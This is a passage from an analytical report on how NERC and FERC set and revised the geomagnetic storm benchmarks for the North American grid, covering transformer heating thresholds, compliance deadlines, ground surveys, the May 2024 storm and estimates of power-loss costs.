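FERC had found other signs that solar storms could threaten grids at low latitudes. In a computer simulation of a storm like that of 1859, the strongest fields extended further towards the equator. A South African study attributed damage in 12 transformers to the storm of October 2003, and researchers had measured about 25 amps per phase in a transformer in southern China. NERC answered that the simulation models were immature and represented a 1-in-150-year storm, and that unusually high GIC had not clearly caused the South African damage. At FERC's conference in March 2016, Backhaus himself recommended adopting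 NERC's analysis for the time being and refining it as better data and models appeared.

### Kappenman and Roodman

John Kappenman, the consultant whose Oak Ridge study predicted permanent damage to transformers, was among the strongest opponents of the benchmark. He gave FERC several examples of past storms in which NERC's model predicted smaller currents than instruments had recorded. This is potentially the most serious kind of objection, because it tests the magnetic data, the ground model and the network model together against the current that does the harm. The foundation also complained that NERC should have used magnetic records and GIC readings from North America instead of data from European magnetometers. Utilities held many of those GIC readings and had not published them.

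David Roodman, an economist who had studied the risk for a philanthropic funder, disagreed with Kappenman about the size of the storm. He told FERC that NERC's benchmark was suitably cautious in magnitude, except perhaps in the far south of the United States. He argued that Kappenman's 100-year storm came largely from misunderstandings of how strong past storms were and how large an area they covered.

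Roodman criticized NERC for choosing only one storm, with a field that was uniform across the region. In real storms, the field's strength and direction vary from place to place, with hot spots inside a larger, weaker field. A storm smaller than the 100-year one might therefore still damage transformers. He wanted FERC to require "a much larger array of events for simulation". This would make the result depend less on getting the value of the 100-year field right, though it would not settle that value. No single field pattern is the worst for every line and transformer, and simulating more events would also help with this problem, which a higher benchmark cannot solve.

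### What FERC decided

FERC approved both the 8 V/km figure and the latitude factor in Order 830 in September 2016. It said that critics of the European data had only speculated that other records would give a higher number. The critics also disagreed about which historical storm to use instead. One wanted a storm like the one in 1859, while another thought that storm was probably rarer than 1 in 100 years.

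FERC gave NERC 18 months to revise the benchmark so that it was "not based solely on spatially-averaged data". As in 2013, it let NERC choose the number. It noted that 20 V/km was a possibility, but that the Los Alamos results suggested it might be too high. It also saw merit in the trade associations' fallback proposal, in which planners could move a hot spot around a map of their network so that the strongest field affected only one area at a time.

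In the same order, FERC addressed the shortage of measurements by requiring utilities to collect GIC and magnetic data and telling NERC to gather such records back to May 2013 and make them available. NERC and most of the industry had opposed compulsory monitoring equipment, although the foundation put the price of a GIC monitor at only $10,000 to $15,000. As a compromise, FERC required the data but let utilities get them from others, such as universities. The trade associations also warned that an attacker might combine GIC readings with other information to work out how the grid was configured. FERC was not persuaded, because the associations had not said what that other information would be.

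NERC also had to produce a research plan within six months. The research had to test averages over smaller squares, such as 100 and 200 km, and re-examine the latitude factor and the ground models. USGS, which had supplied many of those models, told FERC that using one set of flat layers for a large region was a "gross simplification". In the model for the Cascade and Sierra region, Rivera and Backhaus had found a layer whose possible resistivity spanned nearly three orders of magnitude. The research also had to consider whether one record of a storm's rise and fall was enough, which met a small part of Roodman's proposal.

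FERC expected this work to lead to further changes in the standard. Approving a provisional figure was reasonable, because utilities would otherwise have had no benchmark storm to plan for while the research continued. In January 2017, FERC turned down requests for a rehearing from the foundation and others.

### From 17 V/km to 12

NERC responded by keeping the benchmark and adding a second storm, the supplemental event, to represent local peaks. The first working draft set it at 17 V/km. According to NERC's *Meeting Notes Project 2013-03 Geomagnetic Disturbance Mitigation Standard Drafting Team Meeting* (2017), the drafting team discussed the draft on 28 March and described 17 V/km as a statistically derived 100-year peak for individual stations. The draft did not yet include the statistics behind that figure.

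Regis Binder of FERC's staff cautioned the team that if the figure came from Los Alamos, those data did not account for latitude. The eight stations stretched from Estonia to Svalbard, whereas NERC defines its storms at 60°. Pulkkinen replied that the figure came from statistical analysis, and he and Bernabeu agreed to write up the supporting extreme value calculations. Another passage of the NERC draft justifies the number differently, on the grounds that local peaks in past storms were about twice as strong as the field around them, which would turn 8 V/km into 16.

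The calculations produced a lower number. NERC's *Supplemental Geomagnetic Disturbance Event Description* (2017), published that October, sets the second storm at 12 V/km. The team took the largest daily fields at individual European stations from 1993 to 2015, without averaging them, and applied the same methods it had used for the benchmark. The peaks-over-threshold model, fitted to the 143 peaks above 2 V/km, gave a 100-year field of 6.9 V/km, with a 95% interval from 5.4 to 11.9 V/km. Adding the solar cycle to the model hardly changed this result. NERC chose 12 V/km to represent the top of the interval.

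As with the benchmark, the team wrote down a number before it published the statistics, but this time it changed the number when the statistics did not support it. The result still depended on the team's choice of model. The yearly-maximum model with a solar cycle had an upper limit of 18 V/km, which would have allowed the original figure of 17, but NERC again preferred the models that used more of the data.

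The new analysis also makes a fairer comparison with Los Alamos possible, because both sets of figures are now for single stations:

| Source | Field analysed | Central estimate of 100-year field (V/km) | Figure adopted (V/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC, benchmark event | Average over 500 km | 3.7 | 8 |
| NERC, supplemental event | Single stations | About 7 | 12 |
| Rivera and Backhaus | Single stations | 13.2 (mean of eight) | None |

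Using single stations instead of averaged fields raises NERC's estimate by a factor of about 1.9, and using Los Alamos's statistics instead of NERC's raises it by a further factor of about 1.9. The choice of which tail to fit therefore affects the estimate as much as the choice of whether to average, although FERC's order dealt directly only with averaging.

The second storm also has a smaller margin over its own statistics than the first. The benchmark's 8 V/km is 39% above the upper limit of the preferred model, whereas 12 V/km is practically equal to the upper limit of the single-station results. A 39% margin over that limit would have given about 16.5 V/km, close to the figure that the team dropped.

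NERC studied four local peaks to determine the second storm's shape. They lasted two to five minutes and were recorded in Denmark, Greenland, Svalbard and Alaska during the storms of March 1989, October 2003 and March 2015. NERC then took the 1989 Ottawa record used for the benchmark and scaled up five minutes of it, when the field was strongest, until the peak reached 12 V/km. It estimated that such a peak would cover about 100 km from north to south and 500 km from east to west. Planners may apply the stronger field to an area of that size and the benchmark to the rest of the network. A simpler and more pessimistic option is to apply 12 V/km everywhere, again adjusted for latitude and local rock. NERC left the latitude factor unchanged, so Los Alamos's objection to it also applies to the second storm.

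Five trade associations (APPA, EEI, ELCON, LPPC and NRECA) accepted the second assessment but opposed a FERC proposal of May 2018 that would have made utilities correct any weaknesses it revealed. Their *Comments of the American Public Power Association, the Edison Electric Institute* called the proposal premature. The associations argued that NERC had based the storm event on very few observations, that standard software could not yet model uneven fields well, and that local damage was unlikely to start a cascade. They knew of only one GIC-blocking device in service on the grid. They were right that the evidence was thin, but that does not show whether the 12 V/km figure is too high or too low.

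### What the research found

NERC carried out the research plan with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research body, at a cost of about $3.5 million. EPRI's *Review of Peer-Reviewed Research Regarding the Effects of Geomagnetic Latitude on Geoelectric* (2019) examined two newer studies, one of them from Los Alamos. Both found that disturbances weaken roughly tenfold between 60° and 40° latitude, consistent with NERC's formula. The review concluded that no immediate changes were needed.

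This check was not very independent, since Pulkkinen was one of the review's three principal investigators and EPRI acknowledged that the old and new studies used essentially the same magnetic observations. A tenfold drop between 60° and 40° also does not answer the original objection, which was about the latitudes in between. The field could stay strong down to 50°, fall sharply after that, and still be ten times weaker at 40°. EPRI did report that the real curve was more complicated than NERC's and varied with the strength of the storm, and it suggested both as refinements. It also pointed out a mismatch in the benchmark, whose 8 V/km peak comes from averaged fields while its latitude factor comes from single stations. There were too few magnetometers worldwide to calculate the factor from averages.

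NERC's *Informational Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation Regarding Geomagnetic Disturbance* (2021) reported the final results. In simulations of a 100-year storm, the edge of the auroral region, where disturbances are strongest, fell between 43° and 50°. NASA researchers judged this consistent with the existing formula, given the uncertainty about where the edge lies. The results do fit a large drop in the field somewhere between 60° and 40°, but they also place 52° inside the disturbed region, and NERC's formula gives a place at 52° only 40% of the full field. On this point the simulations seem to support Los Alamos at least as much as NERC.

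NERC reported that local peaks were typically 200 to 300 km across and lasted around two and a half minutes. Planners should not model them as smaller than 200 km, so the 100 km width suggested in 2017 looks too narrow. When researchers added a 200 km peak to model networks, currents rose and voltages fell in other parts of the network as well. NERC had originally concluded that network studies could ignore such peaks, so this result is a good reason to have a second storm.

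New surveys of ground conductivity also showed that the old models gave fields that were too low in 30% of the regions studied, including New England and the Piedmont, and too high in 40%. NERC nevertheless found no gap that required revising the standard, and recommended adding the new ground factors at its next periodic review. NERC's online system for collecting utilities' storm measurements had opened in October 2020, and the first reports were due in June 2021.

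## From the reference storm to hardening requirements

NERC's *Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events*, or TPL-007-4, turns a field strength in volts per kilometre into requirements for utilities. FERC approved the standard in March 2020. It covers planners and owners whose networks include a transformer that operates above 200 kV and has an earthed winding on its high-voltage side, through which GIC can flow.

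### From a field to a current

Planners need an ordinary model of their network's power flows and voltages, and a second model that treats the lines, transformers and earth connections as a direct-current circuit so that they can calculate GIC. At least once every 60 months, they must run the benchmark storm through these models for both peak and off-peak demand. Off-peak hours can be the harder case because fewer generators are running to support the voltage.

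For a fixed network, the current through each transformer depends on only two properties of its surroundings. NERC's *Screening Criterion for Transformer Thermal Impact Assessment* gives the formula

GIC = *E*ₑ × *G*ₑ + *E*ₙ × *G*ₙ

where *E*ₑ and *E*ₙ are the eastward and northward parts of the field in V/km, and *G*ₑ and *G*ₙ are the currents, in amps per phase, that a field of 1 V/km in each direction would drive through the transformer. If the total field is *E*, the worst direction gives a current of *E* × √(*G*ₑ² + *G*ₙ²).

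The planner sends this worst-case figure to the transformer's owner. If it is 75 amps per phase or more, the owner has 24 months to assess whether the transformer would overheat. The owner can use a manufacturer's capability curve, a simulation or NERC's table of temperatures, and can also ask the planner for data on how the current would vary during the storm.

The field in that record changes direction, so the current peaks only briefly. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) was concerned that this might understate the heating. NERC replied that a storm's field stays aligned with any one direction for only a few minutes, while hot spots take tens of minutes to develop. This reply is weaker for the parts that heat fastest, whose time constants can be as short as five minutes. FERC left the rule unchanged and ordered more research.

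Planners and owners must then repeat the exercise for the 12 V/km supplemental event, which has a higher threshold for a heating check: 85 amps per phase. The threshold is probably higher because that storm's extra peak is short, so a transformer has less time to heat up.

Planners have a lot of freedom in how they apply the local peak. NERC's *Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events* (2019), a draft guide to compliance, lets them apply 12 V/km to a square 100 km wide and only 1.2 V/km around it. Over a square 500 km wide, that storm averages about 1.6 V/km, a fifth of the benchmark. Planners can also take the simpler option of applying 12 V/km everywhere, which NERC notes represents an event rarer than 1 in 100 years. Two planners with identical networks could therefore both comply after testing them against very different second storms.

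### What counts as passing

Under NERC's criteria, the simulated storm must not cause voltage collapse, cascading failures or uncontrolled islanding, in which the grid breaks up into separate pieces. Planners also set their own voltage limits. The criteria allow the loss of generators, and they allow cutting off some customers if that keeps the rest of the grid running.

For the benchmark storm, the standard adds that such cuts "should be minimized". FERC questioned whether this wording was enforceable. NERC explained that planned cuts should be no larger than necessary to prevent voltage collapse, and FERC accepted the explanation. The standard has no equivalent wording for the supplemental storm.

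Planners must assume that harmonics have already disconnected some lines and voltage-support equipment. This is realistic. Huey's *Transmission System Planned Performance For Geomagnetic Disturbance Events* describes several such disconnections during the May 2024 storm, including harmonic filters on a 345 kV line in western Canada, although the grid as a whole remained stable. But planners may also assume that operators received a warning and prepared for the storm, for example by bringing lines back from maintenance. A utility that passes only with this assumption depends partly on a good forecast.

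A corrective action plan is required only if the whole system fails the criteria, not if a single transformer overheats. The owner of an overheating transformer must suggest any measures that would reduce the heating and send the results to the planner. A utility could therefore expect a 100-year storm to damage a transformer and still comply, provided the grid survived without that transformer. This fits the industry's view that the rule is meant to prevent widespread blackouts, and it leaves the owner to pay for a damaged transformer.

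A corrective action plan must list the weaknesses and the measures that will fix them. NERC's examples include adding, changing or removing equipment, altering protection systems, reducing demand and using operating procedures. The standard does not require any particular device, such as one that blocks GIC. It also omits FERC's earlier demand that a plan go beyond operating procedures and training, but a utility that relies on procedures must state how long it will need them.

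This freedom lets utilities choose the cheapest measure that works on their own network, which is sensible when networks differ so much. It also makes compliance hard to verify. Whether a utility passes depends on a simulation it runs itself, using its own model and voltage limits, and a real storm strong enough to test the result may not arrive for decades.

### The 75-amp threshold and the plotting error

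The threshold of 75 amps per phase comes from thermal models of three transformers. NERC assumed that each was running at full load, with its oil at 80°C, and calculated how hot the metal parts would get in the benchmark storm. The original paper of December 2014 gave peak temperatures of 104 to 150°C at 75 amps. The limit for short emergencies in the industry's guide is 200°C, so there seemed to be a margin of at least 50°C.

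In 2016 NERC found that it had plotted the temperatures incorrectly. The corrected range was 160 to 172°C, which reduced the smallest margin from 50 to 28°C. The error was larger at higher currents. The upper temperature reached 200°C at 180 amps in the original table, but passed 200°C at around 136 amps in the correction.

NERC kept the threshold at 75 amps. It reasoned that 172°C was still well below the limit, that the peak was brief (the temperature sustained for 30 minutes was about 155°C), and that the models overstated heating at high currents. Engineers had measured one transformer's temperatures only at small currents, and NERC extrapolated linearly to higher currents. NERC considers this very conservative, and measurements on another transformer show the heating levelling off as the metal saturates.

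These are reasonable grounds for keeping the threshold. But the correction removed almost half of the apparent margin without changing anyone's duties, which suggests that NERC had not derived 75 amps from a specific safety margin.

Critics had wanted a much lower threshold. Gaunt, who had studied transformer failures in southern Africa, proposed 15 amps because he believed that damage began at currents far below 75. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) called his evidence inconclusive because he had calculated the currents without an exact model of the power system and the conductivity of the ground was uncertain. Kappenman argued that harmonics could overheat some windings before they did the metal parts that NERC had modelled. NERC's team replied that he had calculated the winding currents incorrectly. FERC approved the 75-amp threshold but ordered research into both questions.

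### How much depends on the benchmark

GIC rises in proportion to the field, so changing the benchmark changes how many transformers need a heating check. A hypothetical transformer with *G*ₑ = 5 and *G*ₙ = 3.75, at a site where the adjustments for latitude and rock are both 1, has a worst-case current of 6.25 amps for each V/km. The table shows what would happen to this transformer if NERC had chosen a different benchmark and kept the 75-amp threshold. The temperatures are upper limits from NERC's corrected table, interpolated where necessary.

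| Benchmark field (V/km) | Current (amps per phase) | Heating check required | Peak metal temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.77 | 36 | No | About 144 |
| 8 | 50 | No | 157 |
| 12 | 75 | Yes | 172 |
| 20 | 125 | Yes | About 192 |

This transformer would pass the check even at 20 V/km, so a higher benchmark would mean more analysis for its owner but no new equipment. But a transformer that carries 75 amps at 8 V/km would carry about 188 amps at 20 V/km and reach roughly 239°C, well above the limit.

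The supplemental event has a smaller effect than the increase from 8 to 12 V/km suggests, because its threshold is also higher, at 85 amps. The invented transformer would carry 75 amps in the supplemental storm and still not need a check. One that carries 60 amps in the benchmark storm would carry 90 in the supplemental storm and would need one. The increase in the field also depends on the type of rock, because NERC uses slightly different ground factors for the two storms. The supplemental field is about 1.3 to 1.6 times the benchmark field, depending on the region.

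Adjusting the benchmark for latitude and local rock can remove almost all of the duty to check transformers for heating. The Foundation for Resilient Societies told FERC that the benchmark was 4.53 V/km at the northernmost point in Maine and about 2 V/km in Wisconsin, where the transmission company ATC would not have to check any transformers. These figures came from a critic before the rule took effect. They also concern only heating, and a system with no transformer above 75 amps could still fail the voltage criteria.

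### Deadlines and Order 851

The first version of the standard required corrective plans but set no deadline for carrying them out. In 2016 FERC ordered NERC to add deadlines. A utility now has one year from the end of its assessment to write a plan. It then has two years to complete measures that need no new hardware, such as a change in procedures, and four years to complete those that do.

NERC had opposed deadlines for the measures themselves, partly because utilities might choose quick fixes over better ones that took longer. American Electric Power, a large utility, warned that a one-year deadline for plans would lead companies to treat solar storms in isolation when a general improvement to the network might solve the same problem. The company Emprimus wanted faster action, with a six-month deadline for measures that needed no equipment.

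NERC's second version included the deadlines and the supplemental event, but treated the two storms differently. A utility that failed the benchmark test had to fix the problem, but if the supplemental storm would cause a cascade, the utility only had to evaluate possible actions. In Order 851, *Geomagnetic Disturbance Reliability Standard* (2018), FERC rejected this difference and told NERC to require corrective plans for both.

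NERC argued that the supplemental storm would then in effect replace the benchmark, because many planners would take the simplest option and apply the higher field everywhere. It also thought that the supplemental storm was less certain than the benchmark, and that measures against the benchmark would provide much of the protection anyway. The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency, disagreed, commenting that looking for weaknesses and then leaving them alone was a waste of resources. FERC agreed that utilities should have to fix them. It pointed out that NERC itself had called the supplemental storm a technically justified way to assess local peaks, and that the relevant research was due to finish before the new rule.

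FERC's position was more consistent. If the evidence for the second storm was good enough to require an assessment, uncertainty about the storm's exact size was a weak reason to ignore a cascade the assessment revealed. NERC's concern about cost was still legitimate, but planners can reduce that cost by limiting the stronger field to a small area.

Order 851 also made deadlines harder to extend. NERC's version would have let a utility extend its own timetable for delays beyond its control. FERC required each extension to be approved in advance, case by case. Acceptable reasons include slow permits, long waits for equipment and trouble obtaining land. Canadian utilities can follow a variant that lets them revise the timetable themselves if they document the reasons. Under that variant, the time allowed for measures does not start until any necessary regulatory approval has arrived.

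The industry voted on these changes before they reached FERC, and the new version received 79% approval in the final ballot (NERC, *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval of Proposed*, 2020).

### What utilities have done so far

There is little public evidence of what the assessments have led to. NERC's *Informational Filing of North American Electric Reliability Corporation Regarding TPL-007-4 Corrective Action*, from December 2024, reports that no utility had asked for more time to carry out a corrective plan. NERC did not give the number of plans, the measures utilities had chosen or the cost. The lack of requests could mean that few utilities failed the assessment, that the plans were on schedule, or that most plans relied on cheap changes to procedures.

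It was also too early for many requests. NERC's draft *Implementation Plan* (2019) set a deadline of 1 January 2023 for the first assessments and a year later for the first corrective plans. A utility that used all the available time would have until January 2026 to complete measures without hardware and until January 2028 to install hardware. NERC therefore reported more than a year before the first of these deadlines. The January 2028 deadline comes nearly 15 years after FERC first ordered the rule, and at about the same time as the second round of assessments.

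The standard also keeps most of the results out of public view. Utilities must send their assessments and plans to neighbouring planners, the regional coordinator, and anyone else who asks in writing and has a reliability-related need. They must keep records for auditors but do not have to publish anything. NERC can check compliance, and Huey reports that this standard was one of its enforcement priorities for 2025. Outsiders, however, cannot easily add up the failures or the spending.

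FERC had a chance to collect better information. In the proceedings that led to Order 851, the trade associations suggested that NERC study which measures utilities had installed against the benchmark storm and how well they worked. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency, proposed periodic reports on supplemental events and possible ways to mitigate them. Both offered these proposals as alternatives to mandatory plans for the supplemental storm, but FERC could have required the plans and the studies together. It ordered a report on missed deadlines, which NERC could satisfy by stating that there had been no requests for extensions.

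It is therefore hard to judge whether the standard has made the grid much stronger. The trade associations knew of one GIC-blocking device in 2018, but there is no public count from after the assessments to compare with that.

### Benchmark heat and cold

FERC and NERC have since used the same approach for extreme temperatures. FERC's Order 896 led to the standard TPL-008-1, which requires planners to test the grid against benchmark heat and cold events. NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2024) allows at most five calendar years between assessments, much like the 60 months for solar storms. FERC also wanted corrective plans wherever the grid would fail the criteria.

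The evidence is much better for temperature than for solar storms. Weather stations have recorded temperatures for many decades and in far more places than magnetometers cover, so planners can study real heat waves and cold spells that affected whole regions, and have less need to extrapolate far beyond the data.

The two standards also differ in who defines the event. NERC wrote the strength of the solar storm into TPL-007. Under TPL-008-1, planners must coordinate benchmark temperature events across wide areas, according to *Ontario Enforcement Dates for TPL-008-1* from IESO, Ontario's grid operator. They must also study how the grid behaves in the moments after a disturbance, whereas TPL-007 tests only its steady state. The first requirement of TPL-008-1 took effect in Ontario in July 2026, and the last will take effect in July 2030.

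As the climate warms, temperature readings from several decades ago become a poorer guide to future heat, so planners who weight every year of a long record equally could underestimate the next extreme summer.

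## How the reference storm compares with later evidence

NERC calculated its benchmark storm from European magnetic records and simple models of the ground. Since then, geophysicists have measured how the ground responds to magnetic changes at thousands of sites in the United States, and in May 2024 the grid withstood the strongest storm in two decades. Both provide evidence about whether the benchmark of 8 V/km, scaled for latitude and rock, is about right, although neither directly measures a 100-year storm.

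### What the ground surveys changed

NERC's original ground factors come from one-dimensional models, in which the rock varies only with depth and a uniform magnetic disturbance produces the same electric field throughout a region. Rock also varies horizontally, sometimes within a few tens of kilometres.

A magnetotelluric survey measures the ground's response directly. A crew leaves a magnetometer and electrodes at a site for a few weeks and compares the magnetic and electric records. EarthScope, a programme of the US National Science Foundation, did this across much of the country at sites about 70 km apart. The northward electric field at a site is then

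*E*ₙ = (*Z*₁ × *B*ₙ + *Z*₂ × *B*ₑ) / μ

where *B*ₙ and *B*ₑ are the northward and eastward magnetic changes at a given frequency, μ is the magnetic permeability, and *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are two of the four impedances that the survey measures. A one-dimensional model sets *Z*₁ to zero and uses a single *Z*₂ for the region.

In *Calculation of Voltages in Electric Power Transmission Lines During Historic Geomagnetic Storms* (2018), Lucas, Love and Kelbert compared the two approaches for the storm of March 1989. They studied a square about 600 km wide around Fredericksburg, Virginia, which includes Philadelphia, Washington and Richmond. From the magnetic record of the Fredericksburg observatory, they calculated the electric field at 64 survey sites and added it up along every transmission line above 150 kV. The calculated voltage exceeded 100 V on 16 lines with the regional models and on 62 lines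 with the measured impedances.

When measured impedances replaced the regional models, the calculated voltage fell by more than a factor of ten on some lines and rose by more than a factor of ten on others. Part of the difference came from the direction of the electric field. At one moment in the storm, the regional models had the field pointing mostly north everywhere, so east–west lines appeared safe. With the measured impedances, the field turned towards the west in places, which put high voltages on some of those lines.

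Engineers had justified one-dimensional models partly on the expectation that local differences would average out along a transmission line. Lucas and colleagues found that these differences often don't average out, and suggested that NERC could revisit its benchmark to rely more on measurements. Their result matters mainly for the ground factor β, because NERC defined the 8 V/km peak for Québec's rock.

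The timing of equipment trouble in 1989 is also some evidence that the calculated voltages are realistic. The first report of capacitor trouble at the Elmont substation near Richmond came just as the calculated voltage on a nearby line rose sharply, and more reports came during the main part of the storm. However, these are only a few reports from one substation.

### Virginia's benchmark and its local peaks

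Virginia is a hard test for any regional model because its electric fields vary widely. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (Verma, Bor and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research by Love and colleagues that found both the highest and the lowest 100-year electric fields in the northeastern United States at sites in the state. The high fields occur over resistive rock in and near the Appalachians, and the low ones over the sediments of the coastal plain.

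*Rocks and Soil Electrified by the May 10th Superstorm* (Spaceweather.com, 2024) reports estimates by Jeffrey Love of USGS that the geoelectric field exceeded 10 V/km in Virginia and 9 V/km in the upper Midwest during the May 2024 storm. He estimated that the field in Virginia peaked at almost 22 V/km in March 1989.

The scaled benchmark is much lower. Fredericksburg is at 47.76° geomagnetic latitude, where NERC's formula gives α = 0.24 and a field of about 1.9 V/km on ground like Québec's. Even with the highest β in NERC's table, 1.17, the field is 2.3 V/km at Fredericksburg and about 2.6 V/km at the northern tip of the state. Love's estimate for 2024 is at least four times the benchmark at Fredericksburg, and his estimate for 1989 is more than nine times the benchmark.

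The 1989 storm ought to be a fair comparison for a 100-year benchmark. *Benchmarking the Swedish Power Grid Against a 1-in-100-Year Geoelectric Field Scenario* (Lanabere, Dimmock and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that a storm of that size occurs once in 60 to 100 years, and Love and colleagues estimate about once in 44 years, so a 100-year storm should be at least as strong.

Love's figures are peaks at single sites and NERC's is a regional average, so these ratios do not mean that the benchmark is nine times too weak. A field of 10 V/km along 20 km of a power line produces the same 200 V as 2 V/km along 100 km.

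A better comparison uses the voltage on an actual line. For a 60 km line near Richmond, Lucas and colleagues calculated that the voltage exceeded 250 V for several hours in March 1989, which means the field along the line averaged more than 4 V/km. A uniform field of 2.3 V/km would produce at most about 140 V, and even NERC's supplemental storm would produce no more than about 220 V. The line also exceeded 250 V for several minutes in July 2000, during a weaker storm.

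Adding up the field along the line removes most of the discrepancy, but on this line the 1989 storm was still almost twice the benchmark. The line is not typical, because the measured impedances gave much higher voltages there than the regional model did. On another line closer to the coast, the regional model gave higher voltages.

The result for the Richmond line agrees with NERC's 2021 finding that the old ground models understate the field in the Piedmont, which includes central Virginia. Better ground factors could therefore correct much of the error there without changing the 8 V/km peak.

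### How the grid fared in May 2024

*Monitoring Space Weather Effects on the North American Grid* (Olson, 2026) reports that the grid, including in Virginia, stayed stable and served all connected customers through the three days of the May 2024 solar storm. Mark Olson, who manages NERC's reliability assessments, lists five equipment events. Equipment that supports voltage had two outages, in the Southeast and the mid-Atlantic. In the Northeast, one generator went out of service and operators reduced the output of another. In the Midwest, a device that protects against overvoltage failed or disconnected.

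GIC reached the highest levels in NERC's database, which goes back to 2013. In five of NERC's six regions, it exceeded 90 amps in a transformer's neutral, the connection to earth. The neutral carries the current from all three phases, so in a simple transformer 90 amps corresponds to 30 amps per phase, well below the standard's 75-amp threshold for a heating check. Some currents were higher than 90 amps, but the storm probably exposed few transformers to the levels that concern planners most.

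Operators were also well prepared. The US Space Weather Prediction Center phoned grid coordinators six hours before the storm began, and operators scheduled extra generation, cancelled some maintenance and watched GIC more closely. Olson (2025), in *Gannon Storm*, reports high-temperature alarms on transformers, unexpected line disconnections and the activation of GIC-blocking devices. In 2018, the industry's trade associations knew of only one such device.

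Some grids abroad had more trouble. Slides in NERC's *Geomagnetic Disturbance Workshop* (2024) mention high-voltage lines tripping in northern Europe and British transformers overheating or setting off alarms. Another strong storm in November 2025 caused no reported outages of North American equipment, though one monitor in the Midwest recorded some of the region's highest currents.

None of this tests the grid against a 100-year storm. Lanabere and colleagues put the lowest Dst in May 2024 at about −412 nT, compared with roughly −590 nT in 1989. By Love's estimates, the peak field in Virginia was about half as strong as in 1989. The grid's performance is good evidence that well-prepared operators can handle a storm of this size. It is much less certain that they could handle one twice as strong, because voltage collapse can begin suddenly.

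### What the current monitors recorded

Researchers also used the storm to compare NERC's method with measured currents. Wilkerson, Weigel and colleagues (2025), in *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States*, started with data from 396 sites in NERC's database and 17 from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility. After they removed duplicates and records with large gaps or impossible spikes, 47 sites were left. They discarded about 90% of the NERC records on quality grounds, so compulsory reporting had produced much less usable evidence than the number of monitors suggests.

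At the remaining sites, the maximum GIC had a correlation of 0.54 with latitude alone and 0.62 with β alone. Using both raised the correlation to 0.77, which accounts for about 60% of the variation between sites, but the predictions still had a typical error of 11.6 amps.

This correlation supports NERC's decision to scale the storm by latitude and local rock. It supports the values in the standard less strongly, because Wilkerson and colleagues used latitude itself in place of α and took β from a recalculation based on measured ground response at about 5,000 sites. The correlation also cannot show whether 8 V/km is the right peak, because a benchmark of 4 or 16 V/km with the same scaling factors would correlate with the measurements equally well.

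They also checked TVA's network model at four sites, using electric fields calculated from magnetic measurements made during the storm. The correlation between modelled and measured current was above 0.8 at all four. But the modelled current varied only about a quarter as much as the measured current at Montgomery, and it varied more than the measured current at Bull Run. A model can therefore get the timing of a storm right but the size of the current badly wrong. Elsewhere, monitors less than 10 km apart sometimes recorded almost unrelated currents, which shows how strongly the network's layout affects the current at each site.

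### Errors in the storm and errors in the grid

An assessment against a reference storm estimates both the hazard, which is how strong the electric field will be, and the vulnerability, which is how the grid will respond to that field. The 8 V/km peak, the latitude factor and the ground factor are part of the hazard estimate. The vulnerability estimate includes the transformer heating models, the 75-amp threshold and the simulations of voltage collapse. The network model connects the two by converting the field into currents.

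The two kinds of error can cancel out. If a regulator assumes a storm half as strong as the real one and transformers half as tough, the predicted damage could be about right, but correcting only one of the mistakes would make it wrong. A storm that causes no blackout also does not show whether the assumptions are right. In May 2024 the local field in Virginia was several times the scaled benchmark, and the grid kept working. Such peaks may cover too little of the network to matter, the equipment may be tougher than planners assume, or operators' precautions may have prevented a blackout.

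Better magnetic records and ground surveys also reduce errors in the hazard, whereas errors in vulnerability call for temperature sensors in transformers and more accurate network data. NERC's plotting mistake of 2014, which understated transformer temperatures, was an error in vulnerability. A stronger benchmark storm would have been a poor way to fix it, because it would have led to more heating checks with the same faulty temperatures.

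There is still little evidence on heating. At NERC's workshop in October 2024, five months after the storm, staff described the available temperature measurements as limited. Olson reports that measured GIC agreed well with utilities' models, but adds that more areas need analysis.

### How many people could lose power

A group led from George Mason University in Virginia has made the most complete public attempt to connect the hazard to its consequences. The group calculated the peak electric field at each survey site for storms from 1985 to 2024, then fitted a lognormal curve to the peaks (Oughton, Bor and colleagues, 2024, draft of *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling*). The strongest local field is about 25 V/km in the resulting 100-year map and about 32 V/km in the 250-year map.

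The group then applied these fields to a model of the US grid with 10,464 substations and 16,256 transmission lines. Utilities keep the details of their networks confidential, so the group built the model from public maps and had to guess what kinds of transformers each substation contains. To account for this, it ran many simulations with different plausible values. Each transformer's chance of failure depends on its age and the GIC passing through it. When a substation fails, the people and businesses nearest to it lose power, and the group used a model of trade between industries to estimate the losses to their suppliers.

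The final version appeared in the journal *AGU Advances* in 2026, and Eos, a magazine from the same publisher, reported the main results in September. The draft's figures are higher:

| Storm | Version | People losing power | Total loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-year | Draft | 4.1 million | $1.45 billion |
| 100-year | Final | 3.5 million | $1.22 billion |
| 250-year | Draft | 5.7 million | $2.04 billion |
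| 250-year | Final | About 5 million | $1.81 billion |

The draft gave a 95% interval of $1.30 to $1.60 billion a day for the 100-year storm, and the final estimate is below that interval. Oughton and colleagues acknowledge that the interval covers only uncertainty in the model's inputs. The full range of plausible losses must be much wider, though a reader could easily mistake the interval for it.

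The study counts only failures that begin with transformer heating, and it leaves out voltage collapse and cascading failures. It also does not estimate how long repairs would take, so calculating a total from the daily losses requires an assumption about the length of the outage. Oughton and colleagues therefore regard their results as a lower bound.

That is probably right, but one assumption raises the estimate. In the model, every site reaches its own 100-year peak at the same moment, although real storms peak at different times in different places. The correlation between the simulated currents and TVA's May 2024 measurements ranged from 0.02 to 0.70 across the monitored sites. The estimate is useful for comparing regions and storm sizes, but the national total could be much too high or much too low.

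An earlier study led by Oughton in 2017 estimated much larger losses, from $6.2 to $41.5 billion a day. It assumed blackouts covering 8% to 66% of the US population, whereas the new study calculates which substations fail. In the new model, moving from a 100-year to a 250-year storm raises losses by about half. The assumed extent of the blackout affects the loss estimates far more, which suggests that better knowledge of the grid's vulnerability would now improve them more than a more precise storm scenario would.

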